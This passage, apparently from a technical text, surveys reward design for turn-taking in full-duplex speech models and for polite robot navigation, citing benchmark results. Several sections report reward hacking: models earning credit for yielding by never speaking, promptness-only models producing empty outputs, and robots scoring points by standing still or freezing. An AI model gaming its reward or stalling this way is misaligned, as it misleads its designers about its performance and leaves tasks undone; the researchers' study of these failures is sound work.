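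The effect of a delay may also depend on culture. In *Judgments concerning the valence of inter-turn silence*, Roberts, Margutti and Takano (2011) asked speakers of American English, Italian and Japanese to judge how willing people in telephone conversations were to grant a request or agree with an opinion. The reply came after no silence, 0.6 seconds or 1.2 seconds. In all three groups, a longer silence lowered the ratings, but the groups' average ratings differed. People in each of these cultures therefore seem to judge delays negatively, though not necessarily to the same degree. A table compiled by Levinson and Torreira includes average gaps between turns from a ten-language study, ranging from 0.007 seconds in Japanese to 0.468 seconds in Danish. In conversations in Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, about half of the silences lasted more than 0.9 seconds, according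 to *Expanded transition spaces*, which nevertheless advises caution about cultural explanations.

Even for one visitor, the cost of a delay depends on what she wants. "Where are the toilets?" needs a prompt answer, while "Now, what did I do with that letter?" may need none. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure*, found that people responded within a second to 78% of turns that sought an immediate answer, but to only 7% of rhetorical ones. They also gave eleven speech systems a description of each speaker's habits, such as how long they tend to pause. Replacing it with a description of someone with opposite habits barely changed the systems' timing, whereas people's timing differed substantially between such speakers.

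An engineer can avoid some of these difficulties by letting the visitor signal when she has finished. Some phones have a button that the user holds down while speaking. In the survey by Lea and colleagues, 27 people who stutter had a device with this feature, and all of them rated it useful or better. Several said it made them feel less rushed. A reception robot could offer a similar button to visitors who want one, so that it wouldn't have to infer from silence when those visitors had finished.

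## Training speech models with rewards for turn-taking

A waiting rule relies on a separate program to estimate whether the visitor has finished speaking, and on a person to set the penalties. Engineers can instead train a full-duplex speech model, which listens and speaks at the same time, to decide when to speak. Someone still has to write a reward for good timing, and small details of that reward can make the model speak too readily or stay silent.

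### How reinforcement learning changes a speech model

Most of the experiments below start from Moshi, an open model from the Paris laboratory Kyutai. In each frame of 0.08 seconds, Moshi takes in the user's latest sound and produces sound of its own, along with a text token, which is a word or part of a word. When it has no new word to say, it produces a padding token instead. The text tokens therefore largely determine what Moshi says and when it speaks.

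Ordinary training teaches such a model to predict the next token in recorded conversations. Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, point out that this does not directly improve when utterances start or how long they last. Reinforcement learning can, in these steps:

1. Take a recorded conversation with each speaker on a separate channel, and play one channel to the model as the user.
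2. From the same point in the recording, let the model generate several continuations. They differ because the model picks each token at random, according to its probabilities.
3. Score each continuation with the reward.
4. Subtract the group's average score from each score, and divide by the standard deviation. The result is the continuation's advantage.
5. Make the choices in continuations with a positive advantage more likely and those in the others less likely, while a further penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

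This method is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The recorded speaker cannot react when the model interrupts, whereas a real visitor might stop, frown or complain. This training therefore lacks the sanctions that uphold the norm, and the reward has to replace them.

### ASPIRin's reward

Hsiao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRin*, use a reward with two parts:

- **Interruption score:** the share of the model's utterances that overlap the user's speech by at most 1 second.
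- **Response score:** the share of the model's utterances that start within 1 second of the end of the user's most recent utterance.

The reward is the product of the two shares. Suppose a continuation contains four utterances by the model:

| Utterance | Overlap with the user | Delay before starting | Overlap acceptable? | Prompt? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | none | 0.4 s | yes | yes |
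| 2 | 0.8 s | 0.3 s | yes | yes |
| 3 | none | 1.7 s | yes | no |
| 4 | 2.5 s | 0.2 s | no | yes |

Both shares are 3/4, so the reward is 3/4 × 3/4 = 0.5625. Suppose another continuation of the same recording contains only the first two utterances. Both of its shares are 1, so its reward is 1 and training favours it. If the third utterance was a slow answer to a question, the model gets a higher reward by not answering, because the shares count only what the model says and a missing answer does not lower them.

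The reward does not penalize overlaps of up to a second either. The second utterance in the table could be a reply that starts 0.3 seconds into a visitor's pause and runs into the rest of her sentence. Such a reply interrupts her but still gets full marks on both counts. Some tolerance is reasonable, because brief overlaps are normal in conversation. But a limit of a full second has a different effect in training than at a reception desk. In training, the recorded speaker never gives way, so when the model cuts in early in an utterance, the overlap stays short only if the model soon stops. At the desk, the visitor may stop instead, and the overlap is then just as short even though the robot has taken her turn.

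### Full-Duplex-Bench and the takeover rate

Hsiao and colleagues tested their models on a benchmark by Lin, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Duplex-Bench*. It plays audio clips to a model and checks whether the model takes over. A takeover is any speech by the model other than a backchannel, and a backchannel here must last less than a second and contain fewer than two words. The takeover rate is the share of clips in which the model takes over. Whether a high rate is good depends on the task:

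| Task | Clips | Desired takeover rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user pauses within a turn | 216 recorded, 137 synthetic | low |
| The user talks at length, leaving room for backchannels | 55 recorded | low |
| The user finishes a turn | 119 recorded | high |
| The user interrupts | 200 synthetic | high |

A model that always talks scores 100% on every task and a silent one scores 0%, so the rates mean little unless compared across tasks. In Lin and colleagues' own tests, an early model, dGSLM, took over in 97.5% of the clips where the user had finished, but also in 93.5% of the recorded pauses, so it barely distinguished the two. The then-current version of Google's Gemini Live took over in 65.5% of the clips where the user had finished and 31.0% of the pauses.

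Under the definition of a backchannel, a quick "yes" in answer to a question does not count as taking over, so a model that answers this way appears to have missed its turn. Lin and colleagues also note that they have not linked their measures to what people prefer.

Scores can depend heavily on how the test is set up. Moshi tends to open a conversation with a phrase of its own, which the benchmark can count as a takeover. When Hsiao and colleagues put three seconds of silence before each clip, Moshi's takeover rate in recorded pauses fell from 98.0% to 49.5% without any training. They used this silence in all their later tests.

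### Learning when to speak without unlearning what to say

Hsiao and colleagues first trained Moshi in the ordinary way, in which the reward changes the probability of every text token. If a continuation scores well because it started promptly, all the words in it become more likely, whether or not they made sense. The resulting model was pushy, and its replies were much worse:

| | Moshi before training | Ordinary token-level training | ASPIRin |
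| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takeovers in recorded pauses | 49.5% | 70.4% | 48.6% |
| Takeovers where a backchannel would do | 43.6% | 70.9% | 36.4% |
| Takeovers after the user has finished | 74.8% | 85.7% | 76.5% |
| Rating of replies to interruptions (out of 5) | 3.89 | 3.25 | 3.73 |

When asked to talk about exercise, the model with token-level training rambled about a friend's dog and kept saying "you know." Its total reward rose during training while its interruption score fell, so an engineer who watched only the total would have missed the problem.

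ASPIRin sorts text tokens into two classes, padding and everything else, and training changes only the choice between them. The model can then learn when to speak without being pushed towards particular words. Repeated word pairs made up 5.4% of its output, compared with 11.7% after token-level training.

But ASPIRin's gains over Moshi before training are small. It took over the turn less often when a backchannel would have been enough, but its takeover rate in synthetic pauses rose slightly, from 46.7% to 48.2%. The experiment is stronger evidence that token-level training on timing alone damages a model than that this reward teaches a model to let people finish.

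Ohashi and colleagues got larger improvements with token-level training by using a separate reward for each kind of situation. During a pause, the model is penalized for any long stretch of speech. When the user has finished or interrupted, the penalty grows with the time the model takes to reply, and a language model also rates the content of the reply from a transcript. After training on excerpts from telephone calls, Moshi's takeover rate fell from 52.8% to 41.7% in recorded pauses and rose from 73.9% to 96.6% after finished turns. Since the two rates moved in opposite directions, the model had evidently become better at distinguishing pauses from finished turns.

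Removing one reward at a time showed what each did. When trained without the pause examples, the model spoke at every opportunity and took over in 74% of recorded pauses. Without the examples of finished turns, it took over in only 29% of pauses, but its average delay in replying rose from 0.12 to 0.30 seconds. Without the reward for content, the quality of its replies to interruptions fell from 3.58 to 3.05 out of 5. A reward for content can preserve the quality of a model's replies even when training changes every token.

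### SteerDuplex and credit for silence

Tyagi, Selvakumar and colleagues (2026), in *STEERDUPLEX*, built a model on Moshi that follows spoken instructions about tone and style, then used reinforcement learning to improve its timing. Its rate of cutting in during synthetic pauses fell from 26.5% to 9%. A second training run with a different random seed also reached 9%.

They relied on synthetic pauses because about half of the benchmark's recorded pause clips came from conversations that were also in the model's earlier training data, so a good score on those clips might reflect memorization. The reported figures may still overstate performance somewhat, because they average each model's three best test runs.

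The researchers also used a later version of the benchmark, which plays other sounds while the model is talking, including an interruption, a backchannel from the user and a remark by a third person (*An LLM Is All You Need*, 2026). The model responded correctly to 82.5% of interruptions, up from 72.5%, and kept talking after 80.6% of the user's backchannels, up from 71.4%.

This required closing a loophole in the reward for yielding. A model earns that reward by being silent while the user interrupts, so a model that never speaks earns it without ever having a turn to give up.

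Tyagi and colleagues examined this kind of reward hacking in separate, smaller experiments. They trained a model on one type of reward at a time and looked at 96 of its outputs:

| What the reward covered | Average reward | Empty outputs (of 96) | Score on a common turn-taking test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promptness only | 0.670 | 25 | 0 |
| Text of the reply only | 0.329 | 47 | 0.055 |
| Style of delivery only | 0.336 | 41 | 0 |
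| Sound quality only | 0.522 | 41 | 0 |
| All of these and more | 0.554 | 4 | 0.371 |

The promptness-only model had the highest average reward in the table, 0.670, but about a quarter of its outputs were empty and it scored zero on the turn-taking test. The average rewards are on different scales, so this model did not necessarily do better than the one with 0.554. These results show that an engineer cannot judge a model by the reward it was trained on. The model trained on the combined reward did much better, though it still produced four empty outputs.

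### Repairs and their side effects

For the main model, Tyagi and colleagues made several repairs:

- The model earns credit for yielding only if it was speaking before the interruption.
- An automatic check rejects silent or distorted outputs.
- A continuity reward encourages first responses of about four seconds, so that the model cannot earn credit for promptness with a fragment.
- In a second stage of training, a larger bonus rewards the model for talking on through background noise and through backchannels from the user.

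The last two address the opposite of cutting in, which is stopping for a mere backchannel. A model trained without the continuity rewards kept talking for an average of 1.10 seconds after a backchannel, down from 2.60 seconds before reinforcement learning. A model trained with the repairs kept talking for 3.20 seconds. The two training runs also differed in other ways, so the continuity rewards may not account for the whole difference.

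More training undid the improvement. As the second stage went on, the reward for handling interruptions rose from 0.450 to 0.793, but the time the model kept talking after a backchannel fell from 3.20 to 2.00 seconds, less than before reinforcement learning. Its reward for coping with noise fell from 1.96 to 0.77. One possible cause is that GRPO compares continuations within a group. If they all get the same score for continuity, their advantage on that score is zero, and nothing counteracts the push towards yielding.

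Even the version the researchers chose stopped talking too readily when its partner spoke. In everyday tasks with an automated partner, 32.3% of its utterances ended while the partner was speaking, up from 23.6% before reinforcement learning. Its overall turn-taking score in these dialogues hardly changed, despite the large improvement in synthetic pauses. Two language models rescored a common set of the dialogues, and both gave it a slightly lower score than before reinforcement learning.

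### Finer rewards in HiPLEX

Jung, Park and colleagues (2026), in *HIPLEX*, divide the timing reward into 13 components: three for taking a turn, two for pauses, five for backchannels and three for interruptions. The components for taking a turn are as follows:

- **Onset** is highest for an immediate reply and falls smoothly as the reply gets later. If there is no reply, it is −0.5.
- **Delay** is minus the share of the remaining time that passes before the reply. If there is no reply, it is −1.
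- **Early speech** is −0.5 times the share of the user's turn during which the model was speaking.

Suppose a visitor finishes speaking 6 seconds into a 10-second excerpt. A reply after 1 second takes a quarter of the remaining 4 seconds, so its delay score is −0.25. If the model also spoke for 0.6 seconds during her turn, its early-speech score is −0.5 × 0.1 = −0.05. ASPIRin's reward would penalise neither an overlap that short nor a failure to reply. HiPLEX also allows only 0.16 seconds of overlap before it penalises a model for failing to yield to an interruption.

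Jung and colleagues convert each component into an advantage separately, before weighting and adding them. If the continuations in a group differ only slightly in early speech, the conversion magnifies the differences until they count as much as large ones would. The effective penalty for a cut-in therefore varies from group to group, even if the raw score is always −0.05. In the penalty form, *λ* sets the same penalty for every cut-in.

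HiPLEX also limits which decisions a reward component can affect. If a reply comes two seconds late, ordinary GRPO discourages every choice in the continuation, including the choice to finally start speaking, while HiPLEX discourages only the choices to keep waiting. A model trained with the same rewards applied to randomly selected decisions replied to 6.7% of finished turns, compared with all of them when the rewards were applied to the relevant decisions.

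Training Moshi with HiPLEX reduced its takeovers in recorded pauses from 57.9% to 30.6%, while the researchers' reproduction of Ohashi and colleagues' method reduced them to 45.4%. In synthetic pauses, both methods increased takeovers from 41.6% to 100%. Jung and colleagues did not add silence before the clips. When they tested the model that Ohashi and colleagues had released, it also took over in every synthetic pause, although the published figure was 30.7%. Results from different groups are therefore hard to compare, even on the same benchmark.

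They also applied HiPLEX to PersonaPlex, a version of Moshi that accepts descriptions of a role and a voice. The settings that had worked for Moshi made PersonaPlex almost silent, and halving the size of each training step only delayed this. The researchers had to give more weight to starting to speak. The final model cut its takeovers in recorded pauses from 42.6% to 21.8%, but it also took its turn less often after the user had finished (71.4%, down from 88.2%). It took over less partly because it talked less. Robots trained to move politely among people can likewise end up waiting too much.

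Separating timing from content did not fully protect the content either. When Jung and colleagues trained HiPLEX on timing alone, its replies to interruptions were rated 2.33 out of 5, compared with 4.08 when a language model also scored the content. The same network controls both timing and content, so changing one can worsen the other. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) had better results with timing-only training. In *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning*, they trained a different model only on short stretches around turn changes, backchannels and interruptions. Its timing improved, and its scores on knowledge and reasoning tests rose slightly.

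### Trained judges as rewards

The language models that score content in these experiments read only transcripts, so they are of little use for judging timing. The transcript is the same whether a reply began half a second after the visitor finished or half a second before. Rules can measure that difference, but they cannot distinguish a rude interruption from a helpful prompt. A model that judges the audio of the conversation might do both.

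Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness*, trained such a judge. It takes audio of both speakers, writes one analysis of the content and another of the timing, and then gives a score of 1 if both are acceptable and 0 otherwise. On synthetic dialogues like those in its training data, it agreed with the correct label 98.5% of the time. On real conversations between people and machines, it agreed with human annotators only 77.3% of the time, but this was still better than the general-purpose models in the comparison, including GPT-4o (68.2%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (61.4%). In one example, GPT-4o described an exchange as smooth even though the assistant had cut in on the user. When the last stage of training included no real examples, the judge's agreement with human annotators on real conversations fell to 56.8%.

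A judge with 77% accuracy may be good enough to compare two finished models, but using it as a reward is risky. Training reinforces whatever the judge rewards, including behaviour it rewards by mistake, and a model that generates thousands of continuations has many chances to produce such behaviour. Scoring each continuation 0 or 1 can also leave the model with nothing to learn from, because when every continuation in a group fails, none scores higher than the others. Chen and colleagues had not yet used their judge to train a speech model.

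Li, Wu and colleagues compared a learned reward for timing with explicit rules, and the rules gave more reliable results. However, the rules treat the moment when the person in the recording spoke as the right one, although another person might have spoken earlier or later. For now, the best-supported combination is rules for timing and a language model for content.

### Recordings, automated partners and people

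Most of these results come from recordings or synthetic speech. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) notes that the first version of Full-Duplex-Bench is mostly English, covers single turns and uses a fixed set of clips. In the second version, the model holds a live conversation of several turns with an automated examiner, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime. Unlike a recording, the examiner can react when the model interrupts. But *Instruct-FD* (2026) objects that the examiner makes results harder to reproduce and limits the test to what the examiner can do.

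In *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, Wu, Mazaré and colleagues trained a full-duplex model on preferences drawn from users' conversations, then deployed it and had people evaluate it in conversations of several turns. Their method learns from a fixed set of comparisons between responses and does not generate new continuations during training.

| Work | Conversation partner in the tests |
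| --- | --- |
| Hsiao and colleagues | recorded and synthetic clips |
| Jung and colleagues | recorded and synthetic clips |
| Li, Wu and colleagues | recorded conversations and benchmark clips |
| Ohashi and colleagues | clips, and live conversation with an automated examiner |
| Tyagi and colleagues | clips, and live conversation with an automated examiner |
| Wu and colleagues | people in live conversation |

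Ohashi and colleagues' training improved turn-taking in conversations with the examiner in nearly all conditions. The gains were larger with training data from face-to-face conversations than from telephone calls. Training on telephone data also made PersonaPlex somewhat worse at tasks that tested safety, perhaps because the callers were so agreeable. Language models scored these dialogues, and Ohashi and colleagues acknowledge that people might notice problems that automatic scoring misses.

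### What carries over to a robot

A reception robot could run one of these models, and most of the rewards would still apply because they depend only on who spoke when. The training method is harder to use at the desk because it needs several continuations from the same moment, and a robot cannot return to that moment with a visitor to try another reply. Engineers would have to train the model on recordings or simulated visitors before installing it. The robot would have no practice with a visitor who falls silent after being interrupted, so it would not learn to invite her to continue.

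The training recordings also keep the two speakers on separate channels, whereas a robot's microphone picks up the visitor, the people behind her and the robot's own voice together. A model that mistakes its own voice for an interruption might stop every few words, and this becomes more likely the more strongly training has rewarded yielding. Nearby talk is a problem even in clean audio. When someone in the benchmark clips spoke to another person, Tyagi and colleagues' model correctly kept talking only 48% of the time, so a robot that used it might often stop mid-sentence when a visitor turns to speak to her husband.

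None of these models used a camera, so they could not use a visitor's gaze to detect that she was speaking to her husband. An engineer could add gaze as an input and train on new conversations recorded at the desk. The reward would also need new terms, because a model trained only on two-person conversations has never had to stay silent while two other people talk to each other.

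## Penalising rude movement among people

The reception robot also has to carry parcels across a waiting room without crowding anyone. Crowding is in one respect easier to score than interrupting, because a laser scanner measures distance directly, while no sensor measures whose turn it is to speak. The engineer still has to decide how close is too close, which side the robot should pass on and who should give way.

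### What a close pass costs

Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*, trained a robot to steer from laser scans. The main part of its reward is:

- 1 for reaching the goal
- −0.5 for hitting a person
- −0.05 for hitting an obstacle
- −(0.2 − *d*)/2 × 0.25 for each quarter-second step in which the nearest person is *d* metres away, if *d* is less than 0.2

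A robot that passes someone at 0.1 metres loses 0.0125 per step, or 0.05 if the pass lasts one second. That is a tenth of the penalty for hitting the person.

Taken at face value, under this reward the robot would make a detour of any length that fits within the time limit to avoid losing 0.05. The reward also includes 0.03 for each metre of progress towards the goal, but over a whole trip this adds up to the same amount on any route, and there is no penalty for time.

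Discounting changes this, because it makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, used a rate that takes off a tenth for each second of delay if the robot's preferred speed is 1 metre per second. At that rate and speed, and ignoring the small progress term, a charge of 0.05 justifies the following detours:

| Distance left to the goal | Longest detour worth making |
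| --- | --- |
| 5 m | 0.8 m |
| 10 m | 1.5 m |
| 20 m | 5.0 m |
| 30 m | any length |

The robot is most likely to squeeze past someone when it has nearly arrived, although the person presumably minds just as much at any point in the trip. An engineer can make the trade-off between speed and politeness steadier by penalising time or distance directly and discounting future rewards less.

The threshold of 0.2 metres is also hard to defend. Chen, Liu and colleagues used it in 2018, and *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) still used it. Yet that paper's measure of discomfort counts every approach within 0.5 metres, and Van Der Meer and colleagues also use 0.5 metres when they evaluate their robot. A robot that passes people at 0.3 metres is therefore not penalised in training but scores badly in evaluation.

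Other designers start the penalty at very different distances. In *NavIsaacLab* (2026), it begins at 0.9 metres and applies to walls as well as people. A robot half a metre wide in a two-metre corridor is always within 0.75 metres of a wall, so it would lose points throughout, even with nobody there.

A graded charge avoids the sharp threshold. Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026), in *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, start from the anthropologist Edward Hall's theory that people keep intimate, personal, social and public distances. They surround each simulated person with a field of discomfort that is strongest close up and fades over several metres. The robot loses points when it moves into stronger parts of the field. In a crowded corridor, one of their two networks gave these results:

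| Social term in the reward | Trips completed | Average closest approach | Time within 0.45 m of someone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72% | 0.16 m | 10.9% |
| An earlier distance-based penalty | 67% | 0.34 m | 7.9% |
| Graded field | 74% | 0.67 m | 5.5% |

The extra clearance lengthened the average successful trip only slightly, from 15.4 to 16.2 metres. Nobody asked people whether they preferred the result.

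### Which side to pass on

When two people walk straight towards each other, stepping left takes as long as stepping right. A task reward favours neither side, so a small penalty can settle the choice. In *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017) first trained simulated robots only to arrive quickly without colliding. The robots developed their own conventions, but these were unreliable. Two similar robots passed each other on the right, while two of different sizes and speeds passed on the left.

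To teach the right-hand rule, the researchers added a penalty that applies whenever someone is coming towards the robot, 1 to 4 metres ahead and up to 2 metres to its right. The robot can avoid the penalty by keeping right, so that the person passes on its left. Similar zones discourage overtaking on the right and crossing on the wrong side, and mirroring them produces left-hand rules. *SRL-ORCA* (2023) gets a similar effect by surrounding each robot with an area 1.5 times as wide on its right as on its left, and penalising overlaps between these areas.

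Chen, Everett and colleagues argue that violations of such norms are much easier to specify than the details of polite walking. In their tests, shrinking the zones by 30% lengthened training from 700 to 1,250 episodes but had no major effect on the behaviour the robots learned. Larger zones could make training unstable.

### Yielding and responsibility

Distance penalties don't determine who should go first when two paths cross. In *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026) reward a robot for stopping when someone is in its yield zone, which extends 1.5 metres in front of it and 45 degrees to either side. The robot's scanner sits at ankle height, so it detects people as pairs of moving legs. Let *u* be how far the nearest person has come into the zone, from 0 at the outer edge to 1 at the robot's centre. In each 0.15-second step with someone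 in the zone, the robot gains 0.1*u* if it has practically stopped and loses 0.1*uv* if it is still moving at *v* metres per second.

If a visitor crosses 0.75 metres ahead of the robot, *u* is 0.5. The robot then gains 0.05 per step by stopping and loses 0.05 per step by driving on at 1 metre per second.

Rewarding polite behaviour creates a loophole, much as speech models can earn credit for yielding when they weren't speaking. This robot loses 0.02 points per step, but it gains more than that by standing still in front of anyone closer than 1.2 metres, until a separate penalty for crowding applies at 0.5 metres. If it stood 0.75 metres from a seated visitor for a full run of 500 steps, it would collect 15 points and lose only 9 for running out of time. It would also miss the bonus for reaching its goal, which is evidently enough to prevent this, because the best trained version ran out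 of time in only 0.7% of test runs.

The reward also takes account of who caused a collision:

| Event | Points |
| --- | --- |
| The robot is moving and touches someone in its yield zone | −50 |
| The robot hits a wall or an object | −30 |
| The robot runs out of time | −9 |
| Any other contact with a person | −3.5 |

Suppose the robot has stopped for a visitor, and a man reading his phone walks into it. If every contact carried a 50-point penalty, the robot would lose as much as if it had driven into him. It might then do better to wait in an empty corner and take the 9-point penalty for running out of time. With separate penalties for contact the robot causes and contact a person causes, it loses 3.5 points, so waiting politely among people loses fewer points than avoiding them. The 3.5-point penalty still gives the robot a reason not to stop where people are likely to trip over it. A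 penalty for overlapping speech also needs to distinguish between overlap the robot causes and overlap a person causes.

The test for responsibility is rough. If someone steps out 0.3 metres ahead of a robot moving at 2 metres per second, the robot covers that distance in a single step and cannot react, but it still loses 50 points. This is arguably fair, because it encourages the robot to slow down where people might appear. The penalty of only 3.5 points when a moving robot hits someone beside it, outside the yield zone, is harder to defend. Banisetty, Forer and colleagues (2021), in *Socially Aware Navigation*, quote a participant in a study of nurses working around a hospital robot as saying, "I've already been clipped by it. It does hurt."

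In simulated tests, Vaglio and colleagues' best version reached its goal in 95.1% of runs. It caused a collision with a person or object in 3.3% and had another kind of contact with a person in 0.9%. It had stopped in only 32.4% of the steps when someone was in its yield zone, though it may not need to stop if it can steer around them.

The reward alone did not produce this behaviour. With the same reward but two other learning algorithms, the robot stopped in 14.8% and 5.2% of such steps. When training represented people as discs instead of pairs of legs, the figure fell to 2.9% and the rate of collisions the robot caused rose to 24.5%. The researchers did not train a version with equal penalties for all contacts with people, so how much the responsibility rule contributed is unknown.

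### Discomfort fitted to human behaviour

Kou, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *RLSLM*, replace hand-set distances with a model that psychologists fitted to behavioural experiments. Its discomfort score for one person is

*F* = *I*<sub>agent</sub> × *I*<sub>person</sub> / *d*²,

where *d* is the distance between the two. Each *I* is a sum of three parts: a constant, an amount for the size of the body, and an amount that is largest when that party directly faces the other and zero when it is side-on or turned away. RLSLM divides *F* by a fitted maximum, caps the result at 1 and adds up the scores for everyone present. It subtracts half the total from the reward at each step. (The printed formula adds this term, but the experiments treat it as a cost.)

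With the fitted values, an agent that heads straight for someone from 1 metre away has a score of 0.23 if the person is facing it and 0.16 if the person's back is turned. The score is the same at 1 metre in front of the person as at about 0.84 metres behind. When the agent and the person are face to face, the score peaks at about half a metre.

A hand-set threshold of 0.2 metres treats front and back alike and ignores everything farther away, while RLSLM's discomfort fades gradually and never quite reaches zero. RLSLM also penalises detours explicitly, subtracting 1 point for each 0.45-metre step. Ignoring discounting, two steps at the closest range to one person therefore carry the same penalty as one extra step around them. An engineer still chose that rate by hand, as the experiments supply the shape of the discomfort field but not its weight relative to walking distance.

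Kou and colleagues tested the results in virtual reality with 30 people aged 18 to 29. Each participant stood in the place of one of the people in a scene, watched an agent walk past and rated the experience from 1 to 5. The analysis covers 49 scenes, each with three versions of the agent's path. RLSLM's paths averaged 4.21, which was 1.12 points above the better of two older rule-based planners.

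These ratings come from people the agent passed, so they are better evidence of politeness than distances in a simulator. But the people in the scenes stood still and the agent followed a path computed in advance, so the study did not test how it would respond to someone walking. Neither comparison method was a learned policy with a hand-set distance, so the study does not show that the fitted model caused the difference in ratings. The descriptions on the rating scale also mixed politeness with efficiency.

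In a separate experiment with 42 scenes where one person stood in the way, the full model passed in front of the person 5 times, while a version without the direction-sensitive part did so 23 times.

Soualhi and colleagues found the opposite when they made their own field direction-sensitive. With that field, a robot using one of their networks spent 11.7% of its time within 0.45 metres of someone, compared with 6.6% with a field that ignored direction. The direction-sensitive field also failed to teach the robot to prefer passing behind people. The researchers attribute this to abrupt changes in the penalties as people turned, which they say made learning harder. Their simulated crowd had 15 moving people, while RLSLM's scenes had at most three, all standing still. Their robot also received people's positions but not their headings, which the penalty depended on, so it had to work out the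 headings from people's movements.

A penalty based on distance alone ignores the social situation. Passing half a metre from someone may be fine in a queue but rude if the robot goes between two people who are talking. *SocNavGym* (2023), a simulator for training robots to move among people, therefore includes a reward based on a network that predicts users' opinions of the whole scene.

### Robots that stand still

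A robot can avoid nearly all rude movement by not moving. In the freezing robot problem, the robot's planner predicts everywhere nearby people might go. These areas cover most of the room, so the planner finds no safe move and the robot stays still.

Heavy penalties can have a similar effect on a robot that learns by trial and error. As Soualhi and colleagues raised the weight of their discomfort field, the robot kept further from people. At high weights, however, it avoided gaps it could have used and completed fewer trips. RLSLM became overly cautious when its social weight was four times the normal value. NormGym's penalties also reduced task completion.

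In Van Der Meer and colleagues' tests, the planner that kept its distance best stayed more than 0.5 metres from everyone for 93.5% of its path, but it ran out of time in 18.5% of runs. It stalled when its predictions of where people would go became so uncertain that every path it evaluated seemed likely to end in a collision. In a more open space, it ran out of time in 3.3% of runs. In the first set of tests, one version of the researchers' own robot kept the same distance for 90.1% of its path and ran out of time in 4.0% of runs.

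A robot that stands still does not necessarily keep its distance from people either. A classic planner that treats people as ordinary obstacles ran out of time in 32.1% of the same runs and had the worst record for keeping its distance. Standing still can also make a robot look polite. In Vaglio and colleagues' tests, this planner had the highest yielding score, 64.5%, but it ran out of time in 20.1% of runs, and the researchers suspect that some of its yielding was freezing.

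One proposed solution is to let the robot expect cooperation. Chen, Everett and colleagues point out that people make room for one another, so a planner should predict how they will respond to the robot's movement. Vaglio and colleagues and Van Der Meer and colleagues instead trained their robots among simulated people who could not see the robots. This makes the robot take full responsibility for avoiding people, but gives it no practice at sharing that responsibility.

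Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, propose a different cure. Five people standing close to a robot would normally cost it about five times as much as one, and the total can outweigh any reward for progress. They therefore scale the charge for closeness down as more people surround the robot. They trained it with 11 to 16 simulated people in a space 3 metres square, then tested it with up to 21:

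| Reward | Trips without a collision, 11 people | Trips without a collision, 21 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No charge for closeness | 95.8% | 79.6% |
| Charge without scaling | 97.8% | 80.4% |
| Charge with scaling | 96.2% | 86.4% |

The robot with scaling was stationary less than 1% of the time. But the comparison between rewards measured only trips completed without a collision, so it does not show that scaling prevented freezing or that the robot was polite. People in a packed lift accept distances that they would resent in an empty corridor, so a lower penalty in a crowd may fit the norm, but experiments with simulated people cannot confirm this.

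Zhang and colleagues and Soualhi and colleagues both penalise changes in closeness rather than closeness itself. The robot loses points as it approaches someone and regains them as it leaves. This gives it early feedback without penalising it for every second in a crowd, but it also weakens the penalty. Without discounting, a close pass and a wide one both end with a net penalty of zero. With Soualhi and colleagues' discount of 1% per step, the lasting penalty for staying close is only about 1% of the field's weighted value at each step. More generally, according to a known theorem, a suitably discounted penalty of this kind does not change which policy is best if the robot can observe everything relevant. Such a penalty can help a robot find a good policy, but an engineer who wants politeness to outweigh speed needs a penalty that the robot can't recover by moving away.

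Changing the weight of an ordinary penalty may not produce a sensible compromise either. Suppose the robot can choose among three routes:

| Route | Delay | Discomfort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight through the group | 0 | 10 |
| Slightly to one side | 6 | 6 |
| All the way round the room | 10 | 0 |

No weighted sum of delay and discomfort selects the middle route. As the weight on discomfort rises, the robot switches directly from pushing through the group to going all the way round. Banisetty and colleagues avoid this by reshaping the scores before adding them, so that such compromises can be chosen. They demonstrated their planner on a real robot in a hallway, an art gallery and a queue, and with a group of people.

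Even with these fixes, a penalty does not guarantee that the robot will avoid rude movement. Soualhi and colleagues acknowledge this about their own reward and suggest using their discomfort field in a constraint that the robot has to meet.

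## Using limits and priority orders in place of penalties

A robot with a fixed penalty for breaking a norm will break it whenever the gain is larger than the penalty. The reception robot loses 0.1 points for each second it spends in the pharmacy queue. If the penalty for pushing in is 8 points, the robot will wait in a 60-second queue and lose 6 points, but it will push into a 90-second queue to avoid losing 9. It therefore pushes in only when many people are waiting.

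A penalty of 1,000 would outweigh the wait in any realistic queue, but the robot might still push in by accident. Suppose it has a 0.5% chance of misjudging where the queue ends. That risk lowers its score by 5 points on average, more than the 4 points it nets from a prescription after a 60-second wait, so its best policy is to stop collecting prescriptions.

Instead of choosing penalty weights by hand, engineers can set a limit on norm violations, block forbidden actions as the robot runs, or rank the norms above the task.

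### A budget for violations

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a robot's decision problem. It consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of each next state, which depend only on the present state and action. In a constrained Markov decision process, the robot must maximise its expected task reward while keeping its expected number of norm violations at or below a limit *d*.

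A common way to solve such a problem keeps the penalty *λ* but adjusts it after each batch of experience:

*λ* ← max(0, *λ* + *η*(*V* − *d*))

Here *V* is the average number of violations per visit in the latest batch, and *η* is a step size that sets how fast the penalty changes. The penalty rises while violations exceed the budget and falls while they are below it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls *λ* a "learned price of constraint violation".

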